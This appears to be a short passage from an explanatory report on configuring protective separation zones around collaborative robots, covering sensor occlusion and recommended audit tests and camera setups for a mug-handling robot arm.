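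Systems that keep a robot a set distance from people have to locate those people. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) points out that such methods usually assume a fixed, well-placed sensor supplies the person's position. Researchers have paid little attention to setting up separation zones on real factory floors, where machines and other people block the sensor's view.

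For the mug robot, it makes sense to limit the arm's speed, use a separate person check that can stop the arm at any time, and treat any helpful response from the goal distance as extra protection. The auditor should also run the four pairs on the person check, with enough repeats to rule out a high failure rate. Some pairs should place the rubber hand where the arm hides it from the main camera. A second camera may help, since two outside views raised GPT-5.5's score for recognising contact with a person from 61.5% to 72.6% in tests by Wang and colleagues. The robotics model they tested did not benefit from the extra views, so the auditor should repeat the hidden-hand pairs after adding the camera.
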